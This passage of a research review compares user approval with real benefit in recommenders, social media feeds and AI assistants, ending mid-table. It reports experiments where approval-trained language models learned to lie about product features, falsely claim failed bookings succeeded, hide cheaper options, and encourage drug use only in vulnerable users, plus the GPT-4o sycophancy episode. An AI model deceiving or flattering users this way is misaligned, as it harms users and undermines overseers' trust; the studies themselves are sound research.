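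The estimate covers only the list headed "Customers who bought this also bought". Products with surges were more popular than average, and many were ebooks. A sale could also cause a surge and make the recommended products look expensive by comparison, but the researchers checked the price histories of 30 products and found no noticeable changes. The main doubt is whether people who arrive in a surge are like ordinary visitors. If they are less inclined to browse, recommendations cause a larger share of ordinary visitors' clicks than the researchers estimated.

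In a 2012 randomised experiment that Sharma, Hofman and Watts describe, Belluf and co-authors assigned 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site to see recommendations or not for a month. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. On Amazon, recommendations would cause roughly 8% of visits (a quarter of 30%), an increase of 8% or 9% over the site without them. The close match may be partly luck because the sites are different, but both estimates are far below 30%.

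A click that would have happened anyway can still be useful to the user. The glove buyer who already wanted a hat saves herself a search, while someone who clicks only because of the recommendation may buy a hat she never wears. Neither study measured how useful the clicks were to users.

### Ranking items by uplift

Shops usually judge a recommender by its precision, the share of recommended items that customers buy. Sato, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Uplift-based Evaluation and Optimization of Recommenders*, use two lists to show that high precision doesn't always mean extra sales. A customer buys everything on the first list, which gives it perfect precision, but she would have bought it all without the recommendations, so the list adds no sales. She buys only half of the second list, but she buys those items because the shop recommended them.

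Sato's doctoral thesis, *Optimization and Explanation of Recommenders to Increase the Causal Effect of Recommendations* (2020), gives the method in more detail. For any one customer, each item in the shop is a persuadable, a sure thing, a lost cause or a sleeping dog, as customers were for the marketers. The shop's records narrow down the type but don't settle it:

| | Customer bought it | Customer didn't buy it |
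|---|---|---|
| **Shop recommended it** | Persuadable or sure thing | Lost cause or sleeping dog |
| **Shop didn't recommend it** | Sure thing or sleeping dog | Persuadable or lost cause |

An ordinary recommender treats every purchase as an example of what to recommend. Sato's method treats a purchase made without a recommendation as an example of what to avoid, because the item can't have been persuadable. It takes its good examples from the two cells that may contain persuadable items, which are the items recommended and bought and the items neither recommended nor bought. The second of these cells holds nearly everything in the shop, and the customer will never want most of it. The method therefore counts an item from that cell as a good example only some of the time, with a probability that the analyst tunes on held-out data.

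Sato tested this on records from two grocery retailers and the job site Xing, where clicking on a job, saving it or applying for it counted as a purchase. The table compares lists of 30 items from an ordinary recommender and an uplift recommender of the same type. Sato estimated uplift by comparing purchases of listed items that had been recommended with purchases of those that hadn't, using inverse propensity weights.

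| Records | Share bought, ordinary | Share bought, uplift method | Uplift, ordinary | Uplift, uplift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunnhumby (groceries) | 16.0% | 4.0% | 2.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Tafeng (groceries) | 5.7% | 1.3% | 5.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Xing (jobs) | 1.9% | 1.0% | 11.2 points | 12.7 points |

The uplift can be larger than the share bought because most of the listed items weren't being recommended at the time. The ordinary recommender had higher precision but lower uplift than the uplift recommender on every dataset, though its uplift was only slightly lower on Xing. It tended to list popular groceries, while the uplift recommender listed impulse purchases such as pasta sauce and heat-and-serve meals.

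The grocery results need some caution. In Dunnhumby, an item counted as "recommended" if it appeared in the weekly mailer. In Tafeng, it counted if it was discounted by more than 10%, so the measured uplift includes the effect of the lower price. The weights also correct only for recorded confounders.

To check such methods against known effects, Sato, Takemori and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation*, simulated purchases from the buying habits of Dunnhumby's customers. They tried two patterns of past recommendations, one based on the shop's real promotions and one in which the shop had mostly recommended what each customer already liked. The table shows how much each method's top ten recommendations raised the chance of a purchase:

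| What the method learned to predict | Real promotions | Personalised recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases, whether recommended or not | 2.9 points | 12.0 points |
| Uplift, without correcting for confounding | 5.1 points | 13.2 points |
| Purchases when recommended, corrected for confounding | 8.3 points | 14.8 points |
| Uplift, corrected for confounding | 8.3 points | 14.1 points |

The third method, which marketers would call a response model, was trained with inverse propensity weights. It matched the corrected uplift method on one pattern and slightly beat it on the other. Most of the improvement in these simulations therefore came from correcting for confounding, and subtracting the baseline added little. That won't hold for every shop, but this is another case where a response model was good enough.

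Choosing the right outcome can also remove the need for a baseline. *Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations* (Sato, 2021) shows that a shop can compare two recommenders fairly in an A/B test if it counts each customer's total purchases. The purchases customers would have made anyway are the same on average in both groups, so they cancel out. The baseline also cancels out when an assistant chooses between two answers to the same question.

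The comparison is misleading if the shop counts only purchases of recommended items. In one of Sato's simulations, customers bought 18.7% of the items that an ordinary recommender suggested, a higher share than for either of two uplift methods. Yet the ordinary recommender had the smallest effect of the three, at 3.0 points. But total purchases vary a lot from person to person, so a test based on them needs many users.

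Even a perfect estimate of uplift measures only the outcome the company chose. *Treatment Effect Estimation for User Interest Exploration on Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses causal methods to estimate how a user's clicks would change if a feed contained more or fewer items from each category. It uses click rate as a proxy for satisfaction. If people click on things they later wish they hadn't, the system could estimate its effect on clicks correctly and still make its users less satisfied.

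### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what people engage with to what they say they want. Around that time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each of them. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown. The other was the ten newest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The differences below are in standard deviations:

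| | Algorithm's tweets compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm ranked their tweets than when the newest came first. Engagement and stated preference therefore agreed for tweets as a whole, although users reported very little improvement, but they disagreed for political tweets. Users may have been drawn to arguments that they didn't value on reflection, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a reflective self. But people may also want more political anger than they admit in a survey.

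Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed had much less hostility and didn't show people more from their own side.

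Real feeds have far more than twenty tweets to choose from, so they might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Saying that you want more tweets like this one is still a form of approval, given within moments of reading it. It is probably more considered than a click, but it doesn't measure how a year of such tweets affects someone.

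### Paying people to leave social media

Other researchers have measured how people fare without a platform by paying a random group of users to deactivate their accounts. In one trial, people who left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections reported well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who stayed. In another, before the 2020 election, leaving Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 standard deviations. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) cites both trials, along with a study of Facebook's spread across American colleges between 2004 and 2006. That study estimated that the site's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

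These effects are small. If life satisfaction on a ten-point scale has a standard deviation of 2, as assumed earlier, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations is less than a fifth of a point. Still, the people in the trials had been using Facebook by choice, and many users want money to give it up even for a month. Facebook benefits them if judged by these choices, but does slight harm if judged by their reported well-being. Both measures could be right if people use Facebook for reasons other than feeling good, such as following the news. People may also misjudge how it affects them.

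A deactivation trial compares the whole product with whatever people do instead. It can't show how much of the harm comes from the ranking, since people who leave also lose touch with friends, stop seeing advertisements and get their time back.

### Changing the feed

Trials that change only the feed come closer to testing the ranking. Around the 2020 election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed in date order. In other trials they removed reshared posts, political advertisements or some of the posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes measurably affected polarisation or other political attitudes. Gauthier and co-authors later switched people between algorithmic and date-ordered feeds, and this also left hostility between parties unchanged.

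Two later trials found effects. Piccardi and co-authors used a browser extension to rerank posts on X without the company's help. The trial had 1,256 American participants, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Moving polarising posts down the feed for ten days made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale.

The larger trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. It ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Two alternatives favoured posts that a classifier rated as curious, compassionate or well reasoned, and one of those also demoted insulting or outraged posts. A third showed posts that break political stereotypes. The fourth replaced political posts with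 ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and the fifth added news from credible sources.

Taken together, the five feeds had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one | About 1.5 points smaller, out of 100 |
| Time on X | 0.32 minutes a day more |
| Time on Facebook | 0.37 minutes a day less |
| Time on Reddit | 0.20 minutes a day less |
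| Experiences on the platforms | Slightly worse |
| Well-being and news knowledge | No effect found |

Stray and colleagues note that the warmth gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals two or three years of that growth. On X, people used the site more while becoming slightly less polarised, so a company wouldn't always have to give up engagement to reduce hostility. But lower polarisation may be good for a country without benefiting the person who reads the feed. The measures closest to individual benefit either didn't change or got slightly worse.

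The evidence is fairly fragile. The effect on polarisation was barely statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so people who mostly used their phones still saw a lot of the ordinary feed. A platform that changed its ranking for everyone could have a larger effect, partly because people would write different posts.

Removing unpleasant posts can also backfire. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a six-week trial with 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit. A browser extension hid posts and comments that a classifier rated as toxic (rude or disrespectful) from a randomly chosen group. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations in this group, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of other posts at random had no such effect.

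The most likely explanation is that people felt cut off. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers than from celebrities and organisations. The harm was close to zero among people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions are more about topics than people they know. Even a rude post from a friend may tell someone what their friends are arguing about.

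This is a surprising result from a fairly small trial. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations. The much larger trial by Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, although one of its feeds pushed toxic posts down. Pushing posts down is milder than hiding them, so the two trials don't directly contradict each other. Even so, a platform can't assume people will be better off without posts that look harmful.

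### Signals other than engagement

Platforms could rank posts by users' survey answers, or by buttons such as "do not recommend", instead of by engagement. According to Milli and colleagues, platforms rarely have these signals for a given user and post, so they still rank mainly by engagement. Milli and colleagues cite a report that in late 2021 TikTok predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

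One remedy is to learn which behaviours predict people's survey answers. Suppose people who linger on a video say they wanted more like it 70% of the time if they also save it, but only 30% of the time if they don't. A platform could then give little weight to lingering alone, even for users who never answer a survey. An earlier method by Milli and other researchers works on a similar principle. Another approach uses the timing of return visits, because a visit after some time away may reflect a more deliberate choice than the next click.

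These predictions are surrogates, so they may stop working once a platform ranks by them, for example if video makers start asking viewers to save their videos.

Quality signals don't have to reduce engagement in the long run. In the Facebook holdout described earlier, users whose feeds lacked some quality rules, such as those against clickbait, ended up less active. A company that cared only about long-term engagement would therefore have kept those rules, but the same goal wouldn't protect people from products that harm them while they keep coming back.

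### What carries over to assistants

An assistant that suggests a product, an article or a lawyer is acting as a recommender, so the Amazon results apply to it directly. If it recommends a book that someone was about to buy, it hasn't caused the sale. Claims about how much people use an assistant have a similar problem, because many of their questions would otherwise have gone to a search engine. In the deposit example, the better answer raised success by only 5 points compared with searching the web.

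The baseline matters less when a developer compares two answers by their outcomes, because it cancels out, as it does when a shop counts total purchases.

The evidence on stated preferences is probably more relevant to assistants than the evidence on clicks, because developers train reward models largely on people's judgements of answers. These judgements are more like the responses to Milli and colleagues' survey than like lingering on a tweet. Users in that survey wanted less anger but didn't mind attacks on their political opponents. People who rate answers may likewise prefer the ones that take their side in a dispute.

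Optimizing for a reward may also change an assistant's output more than a feed's. A feed can only reorder posts that people have already written, and the simulated Twitter feed had about twenty to choose from, whereas a language model can write whatever its reward model scores highest. A flaw in the score that slightly reorders a feed could therefore change what an assistant says in every answer.

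The findings on loneliness and polarisation are harder to apply to assistants. Hiding toxic posts seems to have hurt people by removing signs of what their friends were doing, but a private conversation with an assistant contains no posts from friends. Feeds also change what other people write, while an assistant's answer usually affects one person first.

The feed trials' method may be easier to borrow. With users' consent, researchers could use a browser extension to randomly change some of an assistant's answers, then ask the users how they are doing months later. They wouldn't need the developer's help, but they would miss conversations in mobile apps.

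Researchers studying assistants would also have a clearer idea of what to ask. Someone who asks an assistant how to recover a deposit has named an outcome that researchers can check. People who open a feed seldom say what they hope to get from it, so researchers studying feeds have had to choose general measures such as well-being or polarisation.

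## Experiments on language models trained for approval

People often state a goal when they ask an assistant for help, so researchers can train a language model on approval and separately check whether people reach their goals. Liang and colleagues trained some versions of a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, given at the end of the conversation, and others on hindsight ratings, given once the shopper knew more about the purchase. Training on immediate ratings raised shoppers' satisfaction with the conversation but left them worse off.

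### A shop where only the chatbot knows the features

Each shopper has one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot has a list of features and prices, but the shopper can't see the features and has to ask. One case in the study had these televisions:

| Television | Price | Resolution | Utility to a shopper who needs 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
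| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |
| Buys nothing | – | – | 0 |

The study measures benefit as utility. If the product meets the requirement, its utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so A scores 1,438/1,860. The figure for B is based on treating an unspecified feature as missing. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said B was the cheapest set with 8K, and the shopper bought it. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended C.

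No real shoppers took part in the training. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop with the better service. In hindsight training, it also learned whether its purchase met the requirement before it chose. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons to train two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The results for Llama-2-7B, again with simulated shoppers, were:

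| Training | Satisfaction (from −1 to 1) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of shoppers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, since no other result scores below zero. These shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. Satisfaction rose and utility fell as training on immediate ratings continued, and the same happened with chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses.

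### Why simulated consequences remove the incentive to raise false hopes

Liang and colleagues explain the result by comparing a person's expected value before and after the consequences are known. Write s for the facts, such as whether the television has 8K, and z for the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is how well the shopper will do, given the facts and what someone in that state of mind would choose. Then:

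foresight value = sum over s of b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = sum over s of P(s) × U(s, z)

Here b stands for the shopper's own beliefs after the conversation, and P for the probabilities in a model of the world that isn't given the conversation. The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by making the shopper more hopeful, but it can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the shopper does.

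Suppose a shop has one television, its listing doesn't give the resolution, and one in five sets like it has 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't.

| Chatbot's reply | Shopper's belief that it has 8K | Shopper's choice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has 8K | 95% | Buys it | +0.90 | −0.60 |
| The listing doesn't say | 20% | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

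A shopper who rates the conversation straight away will prefer the false assurance, so training on immediate ratings encourages it, while training on hindsight ratings favours the honest reply.

Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could let people come to harm, so Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate the consequences before the rater judges the conversation. The simulation can be wrong. If it gave the television a 40% chance of having 8K, the false assurance would still be worth −0.20, but at 60% the assurance would be worth +0.20 and training would reward it. The chatbot can't cause such errors, though, because the simulator doesn't read what the chatbot wrote. Replacing the 70B simulator with the small model being trained lowered utility only from 0.18 to 0.12.

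Raters still remember the conversation when they give a hindsight rating, so a charming chatbot might get some credit for a bad purchase. The rating also leaves out whatever happens after the simulation stops. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the effect of this omission when later consequences count for less. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, stopping after 50 steps changes the comparison between two chatbots by at most 5% of the gap between the best and worst outcome of a single step. Stopping after 10 steps could change it by about three times that gap. A short simulation is long enough to show whether a television has 8K, but it would miss someone losing a skill over a year.

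### What 200 people thought afterwards

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online, each randomly assigned to one version. Participants received a requirement for a product, picked questions from a menu, read the chatbot's prepared replies and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

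| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05 points. With about 100 people per chatbot, that estimate will typically be off by about 0.14, so a company that tested the two chatbots on immediate satisfaction would have seen no difference between them, even though one led to much better purchases.

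Liang and colleagues also found that, among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have made better purchases. They found no such correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. Immediate approval was therefore a reasonable surrogate for benefit until a chatbot was trained on it. Platforms worry about the same failure when they turn an early measurement into a target.

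This is good evidence that training on approval can reduce benefit, because the researchers measured the two separately and assigned the chatbots at random. It is much less clear how often this happens elsewhere. The models were small and had trained on a narrow task, and another language model provided the training ratings. In a separate check of only ten scenarios, that model's shop preference matched the majority preference among 30 people every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

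The market's design also rewarded lying. Shoppers couldn't look up specifications or read reviews, and they weren't spending their own money. A real shop would notice if 64% of its customers returned their televisions. Every shopper in the study used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether even the better one was more helpful than no assistance.

Hindsight training didn't remove every incentive to mislead. In one case, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had suitable ones at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that only the $950 model qualified. The shopper bought it, found that it did have adjustable racks, and had no reason to complain. Raters learned only about the product they had bought, so the chatbot could still gain by concealing a cheaper one. Liang and colleagues also showed raters full information about every product,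 which brought satisfaction and utility closer together.

### Raters who miss mistakes

Paid raters can usually check more than these shoppers could, but they rarely have time to check everything. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training teaches models to exploit this. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students ten minutes to judge each program. The questions had known answers and the programs had thorough tests, so the researchers could tell when the raters were wrong.

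| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that raters approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

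Training barely changed the share of correct answers. The model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and its faulty programs became harder to read but passed the tests that raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the answers became more accurate and misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code behind this result and found major bugs that may explain much of it. The bugs made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. When the researchers corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

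They don't dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. Wen and colleagues' raters did approve of more wrong answers, but the bugs, rather than ordinary preference training, may have produced the models that fooled them. Until someone repeats the other experiments with corrected code, the figures in the table are weak evidence about the usual effects of RLHF.

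### Training on users' thumbs-up

Ratings from users are cheaper than ratings from paid raters, but they give a model more to exploit because it has information about the user it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of their tests.

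In one test, an assistant's booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In another test, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

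Most people would probably not reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy test with only a small share of users who would. Even when these were 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In marketing terms, it had learned to find its persuadables, because a harmful answer raised these users' approval and would have lowered everyone else's.

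This kind of harm is hard to detect. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none. Training also did not change scores on public tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the truth. Paid raters are less exposed to this targeting because the model usually has no information about them, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

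The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and stopped the booking assistant from lying about its bookings. But the assistant then more often talked users out of travelling, which is harder to spot than lying.

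Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that determined how the simulated users reacted. Their experiments therefore show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would. They cited Wen and colleagues' study of real raters in support, but that support is now weaker. The effect does not seem to be limited to one model, since it also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

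### What went wrong with GPT-4o

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, described earlier, added users' ratings to the training of a product that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI says it combined this with other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

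A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 1.5 points higher:

| Weight on main signal | Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | +0.50 |
| 60% | 40% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.25 |

With β at 0.1, as in earlier examples, training multiplies the odds of the candid answer by about 150 in the first row and divides them by about 12 in the last row. A moderate change in the weights can therefore turn a candid assistant into a flattering one, even when neither signal changes. These weights are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own.

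OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but did not test for it when deciding whether to launch an update. The results of its general behaviour tests looked good. The company launched the update on 24 April, changed the model's system prompt on the night of the 27th to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI's account is useful because the company could see the training data and test results, and because it admits a mistake. It says users' ratings "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to see whether the flattery went away, so we can't say how much of the problem came from the ratings.

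In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published shortly after it withdrew the update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret an answer, as the shoppers did, but it won't help people who never discover that an answer misled them.

### What Claude's users approved of

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude provides the most evidence on what real users approve of. They used an AI classifier to screen 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks. Claude might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements with its own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Usually the user had looked for confirmation of a belief, Claude had supplied it without inventing anything, and the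 user had built on it.

In the rated conversations described earlier, collected between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern changed when the classifier looked for signs that harm had actually happened:

| What the conversation showed | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| A risk of distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions | Above average |
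| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had made a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't true to their values | Well below average |

The likely reason is that people in the last row often said they regretted what they had done, while people who had adopted a false belief usually didn't know it was false. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm once the user has noticed it, much as the shoppers' ratings fell after they learned what they had bought. Many people probably notice only after leaving the conversation, and few would return to change a rating.

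These ratings don't show that training on them would make Claude riskier because, as Sharma and colleagues stress, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Suppose 80% of the ratings on risky conversations are positive, against 70% overall. Training on approval would make risky answers less common if the same users would have given a more careful answer a thumbs-up 90% of the time, but more common if they would have done so only 60% of the time. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, so they don't show which answer a user liked.

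In another test, Sharma and colleagues compared different answers to the same prompt, using a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) instead of users to judge them. They had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations designed to invite risky answers and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. They then used best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one the preference model scores highest.

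Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are risky and N is 4. A preference model that always avoided risky answers would pick one only when all four were risky, which would happen 6% of the time. One that always favoured risky answers would pick one 94% of the time. With the preference model they tested, which Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the share of risky answers stayed about the same as N increased.

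This is mildly reassuring, because the preference model didn't favour risky answers as users' ratings might suggest. But it didn't discourage them either, so a developer who wants fewer of them would need to add something else to the training. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader that identified risky answers was inconsistent. It sometimes passed advice it would otherwise have marked as risky, just because the answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". A noisy grader makes a real preference harder to detect, so the preference model may favour or discourage risky answers more than the test suggests.

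### Measuring sycophancy

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. The sycophancy tests only help if they detect the behaviour that training produces.

A common kind of test changes the opinion or preference that a user expresses and measures how much the model's answer shifts. Liang and colleagues ran one on their shopping chatbots. Lower scores are better, and Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before the shopping training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings. The scores moved in the expected direction, but a developer who saw only the rise from 0.685 to 0.700 would be unlikely to guess that most buyers would want to return their purchases. The chatbot's main fault was lying about televisions, which this kind of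 test is not designed to detect.

Williams and colleagues recommend checking a model's answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, because harmful behaviour may appear only there. Only the developer can do this check, and it requires a judge who can recognise the harm. The AI judges used by Williams and colleagues did this well when a chatbot encouraged drug use, but less well when it subtly discouraged a booking.

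Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations, so they didn't have to guess which prompts would cause trouble. On a four-level severity scale, their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. They published its instructions so that other developers could use them. The classifier can detect that Claude agreed with someone's suspicions about a partner, but not whether the suspicions were correct or what happened to the relationship.

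Researchers also disagree about where sycophancy comes from. In 2024, Williams and colleagues considered it unclear how much comes from preference training and how much from pretraining. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points to preference training, while *Not Just RLHF* (2026) argues that alignment alone won't fix sycophancy in systems of several models. If much of it comes from pretraining, removing approval from the reward would leave some sycophancy, and developers would have to train against it directly.

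Few of these tests show how sycophancy affects the user. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng and co-authors in which people who were in conflict with someone they knew were less willing to try to repair the relationship after talking to a sycophantic model.

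## Trials that compare ratings of assistants with outcomes

Sycophancy tests evaluate an assistant's answers. To find out whether using the assistant leaves people better off, researchers have to follow its users and compare them with people who did something else. Several recent trials have done this for personal advice, teaching, professional work and medical decisions. Most also recorded what users thought of the help. Some collected ratings out of five or ten, and others collected users' estimates of how much time they had saved.

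### Personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The chatbot's instructions varied between the eight groups in how much they stressed safety, whether they called for specific actions and whether they included personal details about the user.

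Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, which had discussed hobbies, 59.5% said the same, since GPT-4o makes suggestions on that subject too.

| | Personal advice compared with talking about hobbies |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 16 points more often |
| Said the advice had made them feel better | No detectable difference |
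| Well-being straight after the conversation | 0.09 lower |
| Well-being two to three weeks later | 0.02 lower (no clear difference) |

The well-being score combines ten questionnaires. At the follow-up, the plausible difference in this score compared with a chat about hobbies ranged from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any lasting advantage was very small.

Three quarters of users followed the advice. Those who did rated its value about one point higher out of five than those who didn't, and their well-being improved more. The same was true of people who followed tips about their hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. A company that ran this trial without the hobby group would probably have been pleased with the results.

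Neither the ratings nor the outcome shows an advantage for personal advice over the control group. The two also agree about personalisation. When the chatbot had personal details, people followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%), those who followed it rated it slightly higher, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than with the other versions. The ratings therefore favoured the version with higher well-being, although it improved well-being no more than a chat about hobbies did.

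The control condition was also a conversation, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. The trial covered only a single session, and a filter removed harmful messages that about 1% of participants would otherwise have seen. General well-being may also be the wrong outcome to measure for some participants, since someone who asks how to change careers could get useful advice and feel no happier three weeks later.

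Ratings can also change without any improvement in the assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had information from a survey about the user, or one that had neither. Ratings of usefulness depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A company that compared ratings before and after adding memory might therefore attribute to memory an effect of familiarity. The trial guards against this error by using the chatbot without personal details as a baseline.

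### Learning with an AI tutor

Teaching suits these comparisons because researchers can test what students know. In *KNOWSIM*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a simulated student for evaluating assistants and checked it against conversations with real people. In the maths part of the study, each person worked on three competition problems with AI tutors. They took a test before and after each conversation and rated the conversation's quality from 1 to 10. Knowledge gain was the share of the available improvement they achieved, so going from 4 to 7 marks out of 10 is a gain of 0.5.

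Across 123 people, higher ratings tended to go with smaller gains (Spearman's ρ = −0.27). The relationship is fairly weak, since ρ compares two rankings and ranges from −1, if one is the reverse of the other, to 1, if they are identical. Lee and colleagues conclude that ratings can't stand in for learning.

That seems right as a warning, but the correlation compares people, not assistants. Students who already knew more maths tended to give higher ratings and had less left to learn. These are the averages from the half of the maths study that compared teaching strategies:

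| Student's level | Average rating | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
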